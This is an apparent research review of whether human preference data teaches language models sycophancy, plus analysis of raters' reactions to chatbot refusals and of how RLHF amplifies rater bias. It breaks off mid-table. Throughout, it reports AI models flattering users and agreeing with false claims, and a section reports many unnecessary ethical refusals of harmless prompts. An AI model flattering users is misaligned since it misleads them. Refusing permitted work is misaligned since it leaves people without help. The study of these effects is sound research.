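Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to fix this by judging whether each user deserved agreement. Their grader, a language model, first lists the claims in the user's message and labels each one valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the response to each claim from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

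The scale measures how agreeable a response is, whether or not the user was right. A separate flag marks inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that should have been challenged. In one of the team's examples, a landlord ignored black mould until the user's daughter fell ill, and the user now plans to open several fake accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. A response is flagged if it goes along with this plan, but not for expressing sympathy for the daughter.

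Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the grader matched the majority label on 275. In the other 24 cases, the grader flagged agreement that most of them thought acceptable, so it is somewhat too strict.

The team then graded about 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user made at least one claim. The gap in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

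| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Tie | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap in points | More agreeable response won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In a tie, the grader gave both responses the same score, so the rater's choice can't show whether they prefer agreement. Ties still lower the gap, so its size depends on how often the scores differed as well as on what raters liked. When ties are excluded, the preference is almost the same in HH-RLHF and Arena, but still much weaker in Community Alignment.

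Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that annotators in Community Alignment, who chose among four responses, picked the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. The figure is low partly because many sets had no single most agreeable response. Random choice would give the same figure if about one set in five had one.

If raters simply like to hear that they are right, they should favour agreement even when they are wrong. The gap for different kinds of claim gives a rough test:

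| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

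HH-RLHF workers strongly preferred agreement with valid claims and showed much less interest in agreement with invalid moral claims. Arena visitors showed the opposite pattern, and their 23.4-point gap is the study's best evidence that raters prefer flattery. However, people visit Arena partly to test models, and in a conversation about a bad moral claim the less agreeable response may well be a lecture or a refusal. Visitors may have chosen the agreeable response because they found the alternative tiresome, rather than because they wanted praise.

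The figures for individual kinds of claim are also imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each is based on more than 100 comparisons. With exactly 100, the margin of error on Arena's 23.4 would be roughly 14 points either way, and the −2.3 in Community Alignment would be indistinguishable from zero. The −2.3 is therefore weak evidence that Community Alignment's annotators penalised undeserved agreement. The difference between the two datasets is harder to attribute to chance.

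### How much comfort to take from the small gaps

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They think raters prefer agreement only with particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions. As further support, they report that preferred responses were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by about 2 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

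But those gaps are small mostly because the grader flagged both responses or neither in more than 80% of pairs. When it flagged exactly one, HH-RLHF workers chose the flagged response 58% of the time, Arena visitors 55%, and Community Alignment annotators 50%. The first two figures are a little below the 59% for agreement of any kind, so those two groups seem to have liked undeserved agreement almost as much as agreement in general, but had fewer chances to choose it.

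The researchers also counted responses that made the opposite mistake of challenging a user who was right. When exactly one response made this mistake, Arena visitors chose it 26% of the time, HH-RLHF workers 41% and Community Alignment annotators 39%. Arena visitors disliked wrongful correction much more than they liked undeserved agreement. This dislike is reasonable, and it probably accounts for some of the overall preference for agreeable responses.

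None of these percentages controls for other differences between the responses. The more agreeable response may also have been longer or clearer. On Arena, the two responses usually come from different models, so if the better model was also friendlier, its responses would win even if nobody cared about friendliness. Sharma and colleagues' formula accounted for other features, but not for whether each user's claim was valid. Nobody has yet published an analysis that accounts for both.

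The measured gaps may also be too small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models grade many of the same HH-RLHF and Arena pairs. Their verdicts on which response was more agreeable, including ties, matched the main grader's in only 54% and 61% of cases. Random grading errors tend to shrink the measured difference between preferred and rejected responses, so a perfect grader would probably find a larger gap. All three graders found a positive gap in every dataset, between 7.1 and 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 and 10.2 for Arena, and 1.5 and 3.4 for Community Alignment.

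The researchers suggest that Community Alignment differs because of how Meta collected it. An Arena visitor picks the response they personally like, while an annotator on a project about diverse values may judge more carefully. This is plausible, but the topics also differed, with users making claims about their own character or abilities in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, 13% of those in HH-RLHF and 10% of those in Arena.

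Community Alignment shows the weakest preference for agreement on claims about the user's character, where a desire for flattery should show most. Among its American annotators, the gap for contested claims of this kind was −14.2 points, so they tended to choose the less flattering response. That figure is based on only 89 choices and is one of 16 reported for Americans, so it could be partly due to chance. Some of the opening prompts also came from Meta, and in those conversations the "user" whose character was in question wasn't the annotator.

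The user's mood may matter more than the topic. The grader judged how open each user seemed to correction, and raters favoured agreement more when the user was defensive or clearly wanted reassurance. For valid claims on Arena, the gap was 21.8 points for the least open users and 13.4 for the most open. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed the same pattern. The stakes had no consistent effect. As they went from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

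### People who talk to an agreeable chatbot

Experiments can settle what these datasets can't, because the experimenter controls how agreeable the chatbot is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and others had people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot took the side of some participants, chosen at random, and they came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends than the others. They also thought the responses were better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

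This is better evidence that agreement itself raises ratings than any of the datasets provide. The participants were also judging advice about their own behaviour, so they had more at stake than most paid raters.

Hall and Hart published a similar experiment with 438 people in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), each participant chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

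People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. As Lee notes, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered one conversation on one kind of problem.

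For preference data, the most useful part of this result is the difference between enjoying a conversation and learning from it. A rater might choose the affirming response when asked which they liked, but the challenging one when asked which taught them more. HH-RLHF workers were asked to choose the more helpful response, while Arena visitors vote for the better one. The two groups still favoured agreeable responses equally often, so a small change in the question may not be enough to change which responses raters favour.

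Participants in both experiments used only one chatbot each, whereas raters compare two responses side by side. Seeing a frank response next to a flattering one might make the flattery more obvious, or it might make the frankness hurt more.

### Vanity, comfort or trust?

The experiment closest to status is by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025). They had people discuss political topics with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who talked to an agreeable chatbot afterwards rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". They also trusted the chatbot more and considered it less biased.

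Agreement from a chatbot can raise people's opinion of themselves, as self-signalling requires, but this may be a side effect rather than the reason they liked the chatbot. Rathje and colleagues separated two ingredients of agreeable conversation and found that validation made it enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme. People may enjoy validation out of vanity, but they may also enjoy it because they want comfort.

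Raters can also choose responses that agree with them because they trust those responses more, without any emotion involved. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) showed that sensible readers will think better of a newspaper whose reports fit what they already believe. The same logic applies to chatbots. Suppose a user is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. They think a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right half the time.

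A good chatbot would agree with this user with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the chatbot agrees, the user should put the probability that it is good at 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the probability should be 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. A user with no vanity would therefore rate the agreeing chatbot much more highly, and would be wrong to do so only if their 80% confidence was misplaced.

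If raters like agreement because it flatters them, they should value it more when it concerns their own actions or work than when it concerns facts such as the boiling point of water. If they like it because they trust responses that match their beliefs, the subject shouldn't matter, provided they are equally sure of both claims. In the Meta results for valid claims, the gaps are similar for the two kinds of claim: 15.1 points for the user's actions and work and 14.5 for facts in HH-RLHF, 11.5 and 14.2 on Arena, and 3.1 and 4.1 in Community Alignment. These results give no sign that raters especially favour agreement about themselves, though the test is rough because the responses to the two kinds of claim may have differed in other ways.

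The desire for comfort is harder to rule out as an explanation. The people in both experiments on personal conflicts were probably upset, and the raters in the Meta datasets liked agreement most when the user wanted reassurance. People who are upset or want reassurance may care more about feeling less alone than about feeling admirable. Separating these motives would require offering people a choice between a response that only comforts and one that only praises, which none of these studies did.

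### Why flattery works on its target

In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk reported that people who receive flattery like the flatterer more than onlookers do. Only the person being flattered has a reason to believe the compliment. This difference between targets and onlookers should matter a great deal for preference data. In earlier experiments, Vonk found that onlookers strongly disliked someone who was charming to superiors and rude to subordinates.

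When a response flatters the user, a user-rater is the target and a third-party rater is an onlooker. If Vonk's finding carries over, a company that relies on third-party raters should get less flattery in its data, even if those raters are as vain as user-raters. None of the dataset analyses tests this, because all three of Meta's datasets come mainly from user-raters. Community Alignment could provide a partial test, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't separate the prompts that annotators wrote from the ones they received.

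Some evidence suggests that flattery from a machine works too. For *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), BJ Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. They told some players that the praise reflected how well they were doing and others that it was unrelated to their performance. Both groups enjoyed the game more and thought more highly of the computer than players who received no praise. The experiment was small and the computer primitive, but the trust account has difficulty explaining the result, because players who knew the praise was empty still liked it even though they could learn nothing from it about the computer's judgement.

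It is less of a problem for self-signalling, although people who know that praise is empty shouldn't treat it as evidence of their ability. Perhaps people enjoy praise and give credit to its source. In that case, raters would favour flattery without any wish for status.

People don't always want praise, though. William Swann and colleagues (1990) asked people with a low opinion of themselves to choose between someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. They tended to choose the favourable judge when they had to decide quickly, but the one who shared their low opinion when they had time to think. If raters are similar, those who work fast should be the most drawn to flattery, and a company that pays by the task may see more of this bias than one that pays by the hour.

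## Do raters prefer responses that display virtue or sophistication?

Any rater can associate themselves with a response that sounds moral or learned, whereas praise flatters only the person who receives it. If many raters want that association, such responses should win more often than their usefulness would justify. In the public datasets, responses that display virtue mostly lose. Responses that sound sophisticated do a little better, although raters seem to reward confidence and tidy formatting more than learning.

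### Finding features without guessing them first

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could only detect preferences that someone had already thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to propose the features instead. They studied seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit comments with users' votes. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because raters might choose those responses for being correct.

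They turned each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to reconstruct each difference from a few features, on average 4 out of 32. The training data didn't include the raters' choices, so the features show only how responses in a dataset tend to differ.

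At this stage a feature is just a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers had GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and describe what set the two responses apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model used that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the labels didn't reliably match the numbers.

The last step brings in the raters' choices, with a formula close to the Bradley-Terry one:

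$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, and $\ell$ is how much longer A is. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The model includes length because raters often favour longer responses, which also have more room for moral asides.

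Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. This is the gap between how often a response wins when it has more of the feature and how often it wins when its rival does. A change of −34 points therefore means that the response with the feature wins about 33 times in 100 and its rival about 67 times. These are the results that bear most directly on virtue:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
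|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Leaves out social justice, the environment and AI | +5 | 10% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgements | −5 | 11% |
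| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives detailed explanations and ethical reasoning | −2 | 7% |

The only hint of a preference for moral talk is the −5 in HH-RLHF, which means that workers slightly preferred responses that expressed emotions or moral judgements. Since the feature combines the two, they may have just liked warmth.

These are all associations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and a feature can be a proxy for something else that raters cared about. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what influenced that dataset's workers.

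### Sustainability where nobody asked for it

The sustainability result corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.71, roughly twice the 0.36 for agreement with the user in HH-RLHF and Arena. It is surprising because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, and choosing the greener response would have been an easy way for them to look virtuous.

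Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user wanted. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response said sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shops. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. Both answers are poor regardless of one's views on the environment.

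Such responses are common in this dataset because Meta asked one model for four responses with "diverse values". One of the four would often bring up a cause whether or not it suited the question. Annotators therefore had to give up a more useful response to choose the virtuous one. They might have mildly liked environmental sentiments and still rejected most of these responses.

The results for other themes support this explanation. Annotators also marked down responses that emphasised community ties (by 20 points), technology (19) or economics (14), so they seem to have disliked most themes that the model imposed on a question. Sustainability could count in a response's favour when it suited the topic. One annotator, explaining their choice of response to a question about paella restaurants, praised the mention of local and sustainable ingredients.

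Still, sustainability lost by more than any of those other themes, so irrelevance may not fully explain the result. Unrequested green advice can also sound like a reproach. Telling someone to think about their website's environmental impact implies that they hadn't, while suggesting that they use more technology doesn't carry that implication.

The annotators' politics are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 75% includes centrists, who may see nothing to gain from appearing environmentally conscious. The preference also varied with politics and country. Movva and colleagues' estimates of how much it varied between individuals imply that about one annotator in ten leaned towards sustainability. It is unclear whether they did so sincerely or for display.

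These annotators also had an audience, because auditors checked their written explanations. A display of virtue should be fairly likely in that setting, but "this answered the question" is also the easiest reason to defend to an auditor.

### Injustice, neutrality and taking a stance

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general features and had GPT-5-mini look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. One feature was talk of systemic injustice, equity or power dynamics. The strength of the preferences for these features varied greatly between datasets, and some preferences reversed. For example, a critical stance that emphasises harms made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment.

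The most detailed evidence on injustice comes from Community Alignment's own features. The largest gain in that dataset, 36 points, went to responses that gave concrete suggestions and didn't turn the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Much of that gain probably came from the concrete suggestions, so the 5-point advantage for leaving out social justice, the environment and AI is a better guide to how annotators felt about those themes. It suggests mild dislike or indifference. Neither figure is evidence that annotators picked talk of injustice to look enlightened.

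PRISM is a more promising place to look for moral display, because its participants had just described their values in writing. Yet they preferred a neutral tone and scored responses that asserted definite opinions 8 points lower. They also valued substance, scoring responses that gave substantive information about abortion 11 points higher and those that said nothing substantive about Israel and Palestine 18 points lower.

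Movva and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted the model to engage but be balanced. That seems sensible and doesn't require a status motive, but somebody who wanted to look fair-minded would have made the same choices. Unless researchers say beforehand which virtue they expect raters to display, almost any result can fit the status account.

The feature descriptions may also be misleading. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions gained 5 points, while one described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone lost 8. The two features presumably differ in some way that the short descriptions don't capture.

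### When the chatbot declines on principle

Arena voters strongly dislike it when a chatbot refuses a request on moral grounds, which is its plainest display of virtue. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Usually one response declined a toxic or sexual request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs made a reward model trained on Arena's votes much safer. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost by 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

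Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as a chatbot saying it can't look up today's gold price. Pasch labelled 3,500 Arena responses by hand, trained a classifier that was right 88% of the time, and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. Ordinary responses won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Most of the remaining results were losses or ties, in roughly similar numbers. Against an ordinary response, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

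Pasch suggests that ethical refusals seem moralising or patronising. Arena voters write the prompts themselves, so a refusal on moral grounds implies that they asked for something improper. They might vote against it to defend their standing, and this status motive would work against responses that sound virtuous.

Another, plainer explanation is that a technical refusal is sometimes the best answer available. If a chatbot can't look up the gold price, for example, a refusal is more useful than a made-up figure. An ethical refusal is rarely more useful to the person who asked than an answer would be.

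People dislike refusals even when nobody questions their morals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (answers the AI had made up). When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, which suggests that part of the annoyance comes from being refused without a reason. Pasch similarly found that longer ethical refusals did noticeably better than shorter ones.

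Users also dislike refusals when they aren't giving ratings. A chatbot's responses vary by chance, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, 7 showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and the other 6 showed no clear effect. People who leave a chat aren't trying to impress anyone. Some may have left because a refusal gave them nothing to follow up, but that is also an ordinary reason to prefer an answer.

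Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal in Pasch's data. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters gave some credit for a justified refusal, but not much. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% to 17% of the time for hate speech and illicit activity, though the hate speech figure comes from only 41 cases.

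A user's intent may matter very little to how people judge a chatbot's refusal. In a user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the chatbot handled a request accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the response was, while the user's intent accounted for about 0.04%.

### AI judges reward refusals more than people do

In a second paper, Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same Arena comparisons. GPT-4o gave ethical refusals a win rate of 31% and Llama 27%, against the voters' 8%. Those raw figures exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties and so had more wins to hand out. The table leaves ties out:

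| Kind of response | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Human voters and AI judges agree closely about ordinary responses and fairly closely about technical refusals. But voters like ethical refusals least, while both AI judges prefer them to technical refusals. This pattern holds after controlling for length and the rival response. Pasch thinks the judges' safety training taught them to see ethical refusals as good behaviour, although the study didn't test this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that AI judges particularly favour refusals that suggest a solution or encourage the user to seek help.

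If a company mixes AI judgements into its preference data, the data can favour principled refusals even if no human rater wants to look principled. An analyst who found this preference would need to know whether a human or an AI made each judgement before attributing it to status signalling.

### Is the difference between datasets an audience effect?

Movva and colleagues found that preferences on Arena and Reddit are often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes help a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM participants disliked more than any other feature in the comparison.

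An audience effect would divide the datasets this way. Arena and Reddit voters are unpaid, and nobody reviews their votes. Raters for the other three datasets worked for researchers who could see each person's choices. Perhaps people are more likely to pick the respectable answer over the joke or the erotic story when an employer can see their choice.

The instructions alone could explain some of the contrast, however, and they probably explain most of it for refusals in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues asked red team workers to pick the more harmful response, which analysts count as the rejected one. The −14 for going along with violent or illegal requests therefore mainly shows that workers could recognise harm when asked to, and it can't show that they wanted to look harmless.

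The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Some Arena visitors want sexual stories that many chatbots won't write, and choosing a story they asked for is different from choosing a crude answer to a question about religion. PRISM participants compared responses from 21 models, some of which engaged with controversial questions that others declined. Community Alignment's responses differ mainly in the values and topics they emphasise, so refusals are rarely a factor.

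Arena's voters also select themselves. Someone whose usual chatbot has refused a request has a good reason to try it on Arena, so its voters may include unusually many people who dislike refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) addresses self-selection by modelling users' decisions to make risky requests alongside their choices between responses.

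In the Tulu 3 collection, which relies on preference ratings from GPT-4o, responses that fulfilled forbidden requests gained 10 points. The effect on Arena was in the same direction, but Tulu 3 had no human raters who could feel watched or unwatched, which makes an audience a less convincing explanation. The Tulu 3 result also conflicts with GPT-4o's preference for refusals in Pasch's study, so the mix of prompts and responses can apparently reverse a preference even when the judge stays the same.

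The contrast is consistent with an audience effect but is very weak evidence for one, because Arena and the paid datasets differ in too many ways.

### Confident answers and complicated ones

A rater could also want to look clever. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran one of the first direct tests of sophistication in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either like an expert, with long words and technical terms, or in short words, as if for a child. Other instructions asked for an authoritative or an uncertain tone. The models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in total. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts' quality from 1 to 5, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

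Quality scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but asking models for assertive or complex language raised the scores only slightly. Asking for uncertainty produced the lowest scores. This may be partly because models given that instruction refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally. The causation behind the correlations could also run the other way, since raters may perceive a response as more confident when they already think it is good.

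To see whether style misled crowdworkers, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the response was assertive. They also thought uncertain responses contained more factual errors than normal ones, when those responses actually contained fewer.

Unlike assertiveness, complexity made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. The researchers themselves counted fewer errors in the complex responses, so a preference for them could be partly deserved. Hosking and colleagues had suspected that complex language would make the writer seem knowledgeable and the content true, but their results support such an effect only for assertiveness. Both findings could arise even if raters didn't care how they themselves looked, because they were judging other people's tasks and people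 can wrongly trust a confident voice even in private.

Later evidence gives little support to the idea that people choose difficult text to seem clever. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific and technical fields compared summaries with simplified versions written by a language model. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, even though choosing it could suggest that they found the original too hard. They weren't asked which version was better overall, and the simplified versions lost some precision by paraphrasing terms such as "NP-hard".

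Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type added 19 points. In Community Alignment, responses lost 48 points for using narrative prose instead of a list, the largest effect in the dataset. They lost 25 for offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details, and 10 for focusing on luxury and exclusivity. Raters who wanted to seem cultivated or rich would presumably have the opposite preferences on all of these. The obvious explanation is that people like answers they can use and read quickly.

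Tastes varied across annotators and datasets. About 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, and the strength of the preference differed by age, gender and education. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a verbose and reflective essay style gained 10 points. A taste for fine prose could still signal status among the minority who share it, and an average across all raters would hide that taste.

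### Do raters know why they chose?

Community Alignment includes annotators' written explanations of their choices, which can be compared with the features of the responses they chose. For 5,000 response pairs, Movva and colleagues had an AI judge check whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four features on which the two responses differed most clearly. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the four features were picked at random from those that didn't apply to the pair.

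So explanations are far from random, but this is a weak test of self-knowledge. The researchers told the judge to ignore direction, so an annotator counted as a match whether they praised a feature or complained about it. More importantly, the features describe how two responses differ, not why a person preferred one of them. Anyone who read the responses and described them accurately would tend to match, even if they had chosen for a reason they didn't mention or notice.

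A mismatch between an annotator's reason and the algorithm's label doesn't prove much either. One annotator liked a plot outline because it was the most structured. The algorithm had labelled the outline as centred on time management because it gave each act a length in minutes. The judge recorded no match, though the annotator's reason seems good.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether people would defend a choice they never made. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Some participants didn't report the swap and defended the response they had rejected. Others didn't report it either, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have known more about their preferences than they could say.

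The important question for the status account is whether people's mistakes about themselves are flattering, but neither study scored explanations for this. Some of the published examples are modest. One annotator chose a cycling itinerary because its list format made the route easier to read and understand, a reason that someone trying to seem sophisticated would be unlikely to give.

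## How much of a rater bias reaches the trained model?

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a trained model, because training moves the model towards whatever scores best. How often this happens is uncertain. Most studies that track sycophancy across training stages use open models whose preference data came from AI systems, so they can't show how much human raters contribute.

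A bias can become stronger or weaker when the reward model learns it from raters, and again when the assistant learns it from the reward model.

### What reward models learn from raters

With unlimited data, a reward model would reproduce raters' choices exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and can pick up shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts involving five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result without the exaggeration, so that both versions had been through a rewrite.

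One question was about the health benefits of exercise. The jargon version of the answer used the phrase "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version included praise for the user's insightful question. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the choices of four reward models.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on slightly more than half of the pairs. They favoured jargon and vague answers much more often than people did. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.18, but the reward models seem to have learned a strong preference for jargon from it.

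An assistant can therefore end up sounding more learned than its raters wanted, so its heavy use of technical terms is poor evidence that raters reward sophistication. The 54.4% figure also only partly reflects human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in the training data as human, but AI models wrote and ranked many of the pairs.

The result for sycophancy was different. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

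Third-party raters, who were reading praise for somebody else's opinion, chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. This fits Vonk's finding that flattery works mainly on its target. But the experiment had no comparison group of users rating praise for their own opinions, and the flattery was so blatant that they might have disliked it too.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which companies use as AI judges, chose the sycophantic version between 75% and 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore increase flattery.

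### How training enlarges a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out what happens when an assistant trains against a biased reward. For an objective like InstructGPT's, with its penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the best possible solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. Training multiplies each probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that InstructGPT's objective also called $\beta$.

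Now let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The paper's main theorem gives the change in how often the assistant agrees:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common if the starting model's agreeing responses tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than its other responses.

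If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average among corrections. When $p$ is close to 0, the change is usually small because there are few agreeing responses for training to reinforce. A model that already gives and maintains the right answer is therefore usually less affected by rater bias.

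When training optimizes the reward only weakly, $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta r$, and the condition simplifies to what Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. Under this condition, agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. In their analysis, if the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes raters' choices, this gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that a rater will pick an agreeing response over a correction.

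Gentle training can make an assistant agree less even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose nine corrections in ten are dull and lose to agreeing responses 60% of the time, while the tenth is so good that it wins 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so gentle training would reduce agreement.

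Harder training can also reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 0, nine in ten agreeing responses earn −0.5, and the tenth is charming and earns 2. Agreeing responses then average −0.25. An assistant that starts out agreeing 30% of the time drops to 29.4% when $\beta$ is 0.5, but rises to 36% when $\beta$ is 1 and 71% when it is 2, because harder training increasingly favours the charming response. A developer who checked for flattery only early in training could miss it.

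### From 30% to 72%

The Meta data on how often raters preferred the more agreeable response roughly indicate how large the effect could be. If agreement earns a constant bonus $d$ and the two kinds of response do not otherwise differ, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\beta d}$.

The bonus that best fits HH-RLHF's split of 35.5% to 24.9% is ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 3 to 7, or 0.43. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds rise to 0.43 × 1.43 = 0.61, so the model agrees 38% of the time. With $\beta$ at 5, the odds rise to 2.5, and the model agrees 72% of the time.

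| Dataset | Bonus for agreement | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
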